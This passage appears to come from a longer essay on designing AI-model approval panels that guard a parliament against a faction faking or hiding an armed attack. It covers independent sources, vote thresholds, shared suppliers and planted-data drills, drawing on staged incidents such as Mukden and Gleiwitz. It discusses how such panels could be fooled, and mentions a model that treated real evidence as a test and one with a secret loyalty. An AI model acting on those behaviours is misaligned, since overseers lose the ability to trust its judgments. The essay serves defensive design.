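| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 2 | 18% |
| 5 | 3 | 8% |
| 7 | 4 | 0% |

The last row applies the 2s + 1 rule again, with three captured contacts. The random choice helps when there is time for only a few calls. It helps less if three models each make three calls and all three models must approve. The faction's chance of winning approval for a false alarm then falls to 0.6%, but its people can block the response to a real attack 46% of the time by denying the attack.

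Some of these contacts should be outside the chain of command, as Hitler was outside the conspirators' when Major Remer spoke to him by telephone. The call also has to reach the right person. A model that calls the speaker through the ministry's exchange may reach a cloned voice, so it needs a separate line or a way for the speaker to sign the reply. It is also safer to limit the models to a list of contacts and a few kinds of question. After the cybersecurity tests of 2026, few governments would want a model that controls armed units to search the internet freely for confirmation.

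### Experiments with divided evidence

Researchers have begun to test what happens when the members of a panel see different evidence. In *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) asked panels of three AI agents to forecast 250 yes-or-no questions from a prediction market, each with up to 20 documents. In one arrangement, all three agents read every document. In the other, all three read the most relevant half, and the researchers divided the rest so that each agent had some documents the others did not. The agents then discussed the question and forecast again.

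The researchers scored the forecasts by average squared error (the Brier score), where lower is better. Panels with the same evidence scored 0.1815, and panels with divided evidence scored 0.1647. Forecasting 23.2%, the actual share of "yes" outcomes, for every question would have scored 0.1782, slightly better than the panels with the same evidence. After one round of discussion, disagreement within those panels had fallen by about three-quarters, and their errors had become almost perfectly correlated.

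In one example, three agents read the same material, and a misleading document led them all to the wrong forecast. When the researchers divided the documents among the agents, one agent kept a separate view and corrected the others. A designer would hope for the same result at the parliament, but this is a single example that the researchers chose to illustrate their method.

Li and colleagues also give a formula for how correlated the errors should be. Let g be the weight of the shared documents in each agent's error. If shared and private documents are equally unreliable, and the errors they cause are independent, the correlation between two agents' errors is:

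g² / (g² + (1 − g)²)

This gives 0.16 when g is 0.3, 0.5 when g is 0.5, and 0.84 when g is 0.7. In the experiment, however, sharing 30%, 50% or 70% of the documents made no significant difference to the score. The researchers suggest this is because the agents passed on the documents they cited, so most useful evidence reached everyone eventually, and it mattered only that somebody had first read some of it alone.

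Part of the gain also came from what the agents told each other. When agents with the same evidence exchanged arguments and cited documents but kept their probabilities to themselves, they scored 0.1649, almost as well as the panels with divided evidence. On a second set of 231 questions, dividing the evidence still helped, scoring 0.2212 compared with 0.2426. The benefit of divided evidence is therefore clear on the second set, but on the first it is hard to separate from the effect of the discussion style.

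The experiment also compared models, but each panel consisted of three copies of one model. With divided evidence and a final statistical correction, panels of GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.1575, DeepSeek-V3.2 0.1626 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 0.1644. GPT-5.4-mini panels whose members all saw the same evidence scored 0.1650 after the same correction. Dividing the evidence therefore made about as much difference as changing the model. A panel that divided the evidence among models from different developers would be a closer test of cross-model agreement.

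None of the documents in these tests were falsified. The researchers distributed them by relevance without considering who had written them, so every agent could have received a document from the same publisher. Discussion could also spread a forgery as efficiently as it spread useful evidence.

Other tests show a risk in dividing evidence among models. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) introduced HiddenBench, a set of problems that no agent can solve from its own information but the group can solve by pooling everything. To qualify automatically, a problem had to be easy for a model with all the facts and hard for one with only its share. Groups of models often failed to combine what they knew. *Consilience* (2026), which describes the benchmark's 65 tasks, relates this to a long-known bias in human groups, whose members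 mention and repeat shared facts more than facts only one of them holds.

At the parliament, this bias would favour the faction. Suppose all three models have the ministry's report of gunmen, but only one has the camera footage showing an empty lobby. In a discussion, the models might mention the gunmen repeatedly and the footage only once. This is another reason to give every model all the sources and have them vote before they talk. To keep some of the benefit that Li and colleagues found, designers could have each model judge a different source alone and record its opinion before opening the others. Nobody has tested that arrangement against a deliberate forgery.

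### The parliament redesigned

In a redesigned version of the example, the models have three sources. The parliament's security service, which answers to the speaker, runs the cameras and has guards in the building. The city's emergency service, which answers to an elected mayor, takes emergency calls and operates gunfire-detecting microphones in the surrounding streets. The interior ministry supplies police reports, drone video and its intelligence summary, which together count as one source.

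Each source signs its data where it collects them and sends them to all three models over its own lines. The sensors report every minute, even when they have detected nothing. Each developer writes its own prompt and signature-checking program. A fresh copy of each model reads the original order along with the evidence. A model approves only if at least two sources confirm an armed attack inside the building. It also calls several randomly chosen members or staff, and it refuses if it still can't tell what is happening after hearing their answers. For an exercise, it needs the speaker's signed consent.

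The security units check the three models' signed approvals themselves, so there is no central program whose count the faction could change.

| What happens | Parliament's service | City's emergency service | Interior ministry | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The ministry invents an attack | Quiet | Quiet | Attack | The units stay out |
| The ministry hides a real attack | Attack | Attack | Quiet | The units enter |
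| The ministry calls the entry an exercise | No consent from the speaker | Quiet | Exercise | The units stay out |
| The ministry and the city service invent an attack | Quiet | Attack | Attack | The units may enter |
| The ministry and the city service hide a real attack | Attack | Quiet | Quiet | The units stay out |

The first row is the faction's original plan, which now fails unless the models make a mistake or another source happens to give a false alarm. In the fourth row, the last obstacle is the models' own calls to members, who would contradict both services if they answered from a peaceful chamber. But the faction may have cut their phones.

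To withstand the capture of two sources, the parliament would need five sources and three confirmations. It could add a public broadcaster with journalists inside the parliament building and the guards of a constitutional court that overlooks it. But if the cabinet appoints the head of the broadcaster, the broadcaster would not be independent of the ministry, and the parliament would have only four independent sources.

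## What does input diversity cost, and what can still defeat it?

Input diversity makes the units miss some emergencies, because they may not move until several sources have detected an attack. It also lets anyone who controls a source obstruct a lawful defence. The faction can still defeat input diversity by staging an attack, which even perfectly separate sources will accurately report.

### Missed emergencies

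Suppose the parliament has four independent sources, and each confirms a real attack 95% of the time. All four confirm 81% of real attacks (0.95⁴), and at least three confirm 98.6%. Accepting three confirmations instead of four therefore avoids most missed emergencies, but it also lets a faction fake an attack by capturing only three sources.

| Confirmations required, out of four | Real attacks confirmed | Real attacks confirmed if a faction silences one source | Captures needed to invent an attack | Captures needed to block every response |
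| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 81% | 0% | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 98.6% | 86% | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 99.95% | 99.3% | 2 | 3 |

The last two columns always add up to five, one more than the number of sources. With four sources, a designer can only trade protection against invented attacks for protection against blocked responses. A fifth source would improve one without weakening the other.

Requiring four confirmations instead of three misses about 17 more of every 100 real attacks, and the only added protection is against a faction that controls exactly three sources. If a successful coup would be ten times as harmful as a missed attack, the stricter rule is worth it only if such a faction strikes at least once for every 58 real attacks. A faction that controls three separate institutions should be very rare in a healthy democracy, so three confirmations are probably better there.

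The models' own refusals lower the response rate further. If three models each approve 95% of confirmed attacks, the units respond to 85% of real attacks under the looser rule and 70% under the stricter one.

These figures assume that the sources miss attacks independently. If one attack in twenty begins with a power cut that disables every source, no rule can detect more than 95% of attacks. Waiting for more sources also adds delay. If the four sources report after one, two, four and fifteen minutes, waiting for all of them takes eleven minutes longer than waiting for the first three.

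### The power to block a lawful defence

Under the strictest rule, anyone who controls one source can block the parliament's defence without inventing anything. A mayor who sympathises with the attackers, for example, could have the emergency service report late or schedule microphone maintenance for that evening.

The response should require a fixed number of sources to agree, even when some have gone silent. If it required, for example, three-quarters of those still reporting, a faction that had captured one of four sources could cut the lines to the other three, and its own report would count as 100%. With a fixed number, however, attackers who cut enough lines can block the response.

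Blocking does less harm if a refused request goes straight to human police who can act without the models. The system could also require each source to sign its denial, so that an official who reports that a building is quiet while gunmen are in the lobby leaves evidence for a trial. That would deter a corrupt official more than it would deter a faction that expects to control the courts.

### Separate sources and shared intelligence

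Keeping information separate can hide a threat. According to passages from the 9/11 Commission's report collected in *How to do it?*, no single official had the authority to collect what every US agency knew. The Commission recommended that agencies share their knowledge through a network that crosses the government's traditional boundaries.

Congress responded with a reform act in 2004. According to the Center for Public Integrity, the act created a director of national intelligence, established the National Counterterrorism Center to bring together the work of many agencies, and required action to help agencies share information about terrorism.

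Input diversity conflicts with these reforms less than it seems to, because finding a plot and confirming an alarm are different tasks. Evidence of a plot may be scattered, for example with a visa in one agency's files and a payment in another's, and neither looks alarming until someone puts them together. Separate sources can more easily confirm a report of an armed attack on a building, since each can check the same claim for itself.

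Agencies could therefore copy their records into a shared store, where analysts look for plots. Each source would also send its signed originals directly to the models. A conclusion from the shared store could start an investigation or raise an alarm, but it would not count as a confirmation. The models would therefore not approve a raid on a plot that only the combined records reveal. People would have to decide on such raids, and they usually have more time to do so than during an attack in progress.

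Stopping people from repeating what they read in the shared store is harder. Suppose two of three sources must confirm an attack, and a faction has captured one of them. If each honest source has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the faction gets a second confirmation 2% of the time. If staff at each honest source instead repeat the faction's story 20% of the time, that rises to 36%. Staff should record what they have seen before they open the shared report, though police officers listening to the same radio channel can hardly avoid hearing each other.

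Sharing can also remove information that the models need. The Commission proposed that agencies separate the data in a report from the sources and methods behind them. This protects informants, but readers may be unable to tell whether two reports come from the same person. The estimate that credited Curveball's story to "multiple sensitive sources" had this problem. An agency could instead label all of an informant's reports with the same random code. The code would show a model that a hundred reports came from one informant without revealing who it was. If two agencies used the same informant, someone would still have to match the two codes.

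In one respect the Commission's advice supports input diversity. It distinguished between cooperation and joint action. In cooperation, one agency defines the problem and asks the others for help, while in joint action the agencies define it together from the start. The parliament example is a case of cooperation, because the interior ministry defines the problem as an armed attack and everyone else helps solve it. The ministry would find it harder to impose a false framing if people from several institutions had to describe the situation together.

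### Real events that a faction stages

In March 1931, Japanese army officers planned a coup that would have begun with a real riot. According to the judgment of the IMTFE, the postwar war crimes tribunal in Tokyo, the officers meant to start a demonstration against the parliament, let it become a clash with the police, and expand the disorder until it justified martial law. The army would then dissolve the parliament and seize the government. The plotters had obtained 300 practice bombs to frighten the crowd and make the riot look worse. They abandoned the plan after a civilian accomplice wrote an excited letter to the war minister, who realised what they intended and ordered them to stop.

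More sensors outside the parliament would not have exposed this plot. Cameras, microphones and emergency callers would all have accurately reported disorder and explosions. A faction that arranges the event itself is a common source of all these reports. The evidence against these plotters was in the letter, and perhaps in the records of whoever supplied the bombs.

Officers of Japan's Kwantung Army staged an attack that September. At about 10 p.m. on the 18th, an explosion damaged the Japanese-owned South Manchuria Railway near Mukden, in north-east China. The army blamed Chinese soldiers. At 11:30 it attacked their barracks and the walled city, and its forces went into action at almost the same time along about 400 miles of railway. The IMTFE held that the Japanese had planned and carried out the incident.

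A sensor on the track would have confirmed the explosion, but other evidence cast doubt on the army's story. The next train passed over the damaged rail and reached Mukden on time. An officer at Fushun, an hour and a half away, had already warned railway officials that an acute situation might arise after 17 September and told them to arrange trains. The Chinese barracks were brightly lit when the Japanese attacked, and most of the soldiers inside fled.

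The defence replied that the Kwantung Army needed an emergency plan because its roughly 10,000 men faced 200,000, and that the officer at Fushun had only guessed the date. The tribunal rejected the claim about guessing, but the point about planning has some merit. Suppose the responding units are already on standby in 90% of staged attacks and in 40% of real ones, since real attacks often follow warnings. If staged and real attacks seem equally likely at first, learning that the units were on standby raises the chance of staging from 50% to only 69%. Foreknowledge of the date is much stronger evidence, because genuine warnings are rarely so exact.

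People outside the army had some of this evidence before the explosion. Japan's consul-general had telegraphed the foreign minister that a company commander expected a big incident within a week. The foreign minister complained to the war minister, who sent a general to stop the plot. But the general did not want to interfere, and he let the plotters entertain him at an inn, where he heard the firing in the distance. When a consular official urged the officers to negotiate that night, one of them drew his sword.

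Japan's government had a separate channel of information, but the people who used it could not hold back the troops. Evidence about who caused an attack would protect the parliament only if the models received it before they voted and could refuse because of it.

The League of Nations sent a commission under Lord Lytton to investigate. The commission accepted that there had been an explosion but considered the damage too slight to justify military action. According to Time's *Five Wise Westerners*, it also found that the operations that night could not be "regarded as measures of legitimate self-defense". Its report appeared in October 1932, more than a year after the explosion, when Japan had already set up a puppet state in Manchuria.

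On 31 August 1939, SS men seized the radio station in Gleiwitz, a German town near the Polish border, and broadcast a message in Polish. According to German History in Documents and Images' *Alleged War Guilt*, the SS staged a series of such "Polish provocations" that night on Hitler's instructions, and Germany presented its invasion of Poland the next morning as defensive. The broadcast was real, so listeners in different towns would have agreed about what they heard. The incidents also seemed to corroborate each other, although one organisation had planned them all.

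The Gestapo had arrested a local man, Franciszek Honiok, the day before. They drugged him, shot him and left his body at the station as false evidence of a Polish attack. The arrest record or a neutral examination of the body could have exposed this, but Germany allowed no neutral party to investigate in detail. Much of what historians know about the raid comes from the sworn statement of Alfred Naujocks, the SS officer who led it.

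These cases suggest that the models at the parliament should receive, alongside the sensor feeds, records such as the security units' readiness logs for the preceding days, lists of weapons and explosives issued, and any identification of the gunmen by a body outside the interior ministry. Identifying gunmen takes time, however, and the members may need help within minutes.

A more dependable response is to limit what an approval permits. The models could allow the units to stop the gunmen and escort the members to safety, under the speaker's direction, for two hours. To stay longer or detain anyone, the units would need a new approval with its own evidence. At Mukden, the army used a damaged rail to begin occupying Manchuria, though the cabinet resolved the next day not to expand the incident. A faction that stages an attack on the parliament also needs the units to do more than defeat the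 gunmen. The limit would fail if the faction could achieve its aim within the two hours, for example by keeping the members away from a vote.

### When one government controls every source

In some countries, the government lawfully appoints the heads of the police, emergency services, intelligence agencies and public broadcaster, so in an executive coup these institutions count as a single source.

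The best reply is to use sources outside the executive, such as the parliament, the courts and the cities. Journalists or a foreign partner could also be sources, but both have drawbacks. The government may control journalists' access to the building. A foreign partner may have its own reasons to want the coup, and many parliaments would object to giving another state any say in their defence.

A government can also gain control of a source after the system is in place, for instance by cutting its budget or replacing its director. The models could disregard any source whose director had changed in the past six months, unless the opposition had agreed to the appointment. The government might then try to block a response by replacing directors to disqualify their sources. If a response required confirmation from three of five sources, it would still be possible after two were disqualified,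 but all three remaining sources would have to confirm the attack.

None of this works if the plotters control the executive, the parliament, the courts and the cities. A country close to that position would be safer if human officers, who can refuse, still had to carry out the orders at the building.

### How separate sources come to share a supplier

Sources can lose their independence without anyone intending it. Suppose three agencies start with their own computers, and each later moves to a cloud provider to save money. If each picks one of three providers at random, there is a 78% chance that at least two will share a provider, and with four agencies an overlap is certain.

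A shared provider does less damage if the agencies sign their data before uploading it. But if they also store their signing keys with the provider, it can forge any of their data.

Satellite timing is easier to overlook. Cameras, microphones and telephone networks may all set their clocks by the same satellite signal. Someone who imitates that signal near the parliament could shift all the clocks at once, and software that rejects records with the wrong time would then discard genuine evidence from every source. Giving each source its own accurate clock can guard against this.

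Separate agencies may also hire the same contractor because it is the best available, as four AI developers did with Irregular. A contractor who updates the software for both the parliament's cameras and the city's microphones could falsify the output of both, even though the speaker still controls the cameras and the mayor still controls the microphones.

A single audit when the system opens will miss all of these changes. Auditors need to repeat it every year and whenever a source changes supplier, asking who hosts the source's data, holds its keys, sets its clocks, maintains its equipment and owns its contractors. They can then recalculate the smallest group that could falsify enough sources to win approval. Agencies may not know who their suppliers' suppliers are, so auditors should also switch off one provider at a time, with human guards standing by, and see which sources stop reporting.

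### Drills with planted false data

Switching off a provider shows which sources depend on it to operate, but not whether false information can spread between sources. To test that, auditors can plant an invented report in one source with a unique detail, such as the name of a street that doesn't exist. If the name appears in a second source's report, either the two sources share a path or someone copied from one to the other. The same drill shows whether the models approve.

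A few successful drills prove little. If the models correctly refuse in all twelve monthly drills, their true failure rate could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 1% would take 299 drills without a failure. Testers could run that many on copies of the models, but hardly on the staff and communication lines that supply the models' inputs. Even then, the result would cover only the kinds of deception the testers had thought of.

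Planting false data is also dangerous, as NORAD discovered in 1979 when test data appeared as a Soviet attack. Someone outside the operations centre should physically disconnect the units before each drill, and human guards should protect the building while they are disconnected. Twelve one-hour drills a year would take the units out of service only 0.14% of the time.

The testers shouldn't tell the models when an alarm is a drill, because the models might respond differently to a real one. But models that expect frequent drills might treat real evidence as staged, as Mythos 5 did when it reached real systems. Designers could instruct the models to treat every alarm as real and rely on the disconnected units to prevent harm.

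A faction could use a drill as cover. For several nights before the attack at Mukden, the Kwantung Army held manoeuvres with heavy rifle and machine-gun fire near the Chinese barracks, so more gunfire there on 18 September would not have seemed unusual. The people who command the units should therefore have no say in when drills take place.

### Another model or another source?

Whether another source or another model helps more against ordinary false alarms depends on how many of each the system already has. The table uses the earlier figures, in which a source falsely reports an attack on 1% of quiet evenings, and a model approves 95% of the time when the evidence justifies it and 2% when it does not. Every model sees every source and should approve only if all of them report an attack. The sources never miss a real attack, and all errors are independent. The table shows likelihood ratios,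 and a higher ratio means that unanimous approval is stronger evidence of a real attack.

| Starting point | Ratio now | After adding a model | After adding a source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 model, 1 source | 32 | 96 | 47 |
| 2 models, 1 source | 96 | 100 | about 1,800 |
| 2 models, 2 sources | about 1,800 | about 9,100 | about 2,300 |

With one model and one source, the model makes more mistakes than the source, so adding a second model helps more than adding a second source. With two models, the source causes most of the false approvals, and a third model barely helps. Adding a second source makes the models the weaker part again. If the models make the same mistakes, extra models would help less than the table suggests, which would be a reason to add sources instead.

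If a faction has captured the only source, adding models would only make the panel more reluctant to approve anything. The panel needs three sources to withstand the capture of one, so a government that depends on a single source and fears a coup should budget for two more.

Nobody has published prices for such a system. Adding another commercial model is probably much cheaper than adding a new source, since a model needs little more than a contract and some software, while a source needs equipment, staff and an institution that the government cannot easily take over. Giving an existing source its own line to the models may be cheaper still. If the parliament already owns cameras but sends the pictures through the operations centre, sending them directly to the models could add an independent source without buying new cameras.

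It is better to spend on another model than on another source when at least three sources are already under separate control and tests show that the new model catches mistakes the others miss. The same is true when the system has only one model and the main concern is a corrupt developer, because accurate evidence does not restrain a model with a secret loyalty.

Adding another source is the better use of money when the models still depend on one institution, provided that a faction could not easily capture the new source too and that its evidence bears on the claim used to justify the order. The money would do more good paying for investigators who can trace the attackers if the most likely plot is a staged attack, or for a judge the models can reach at night if it is a disputed reading of the constitution.
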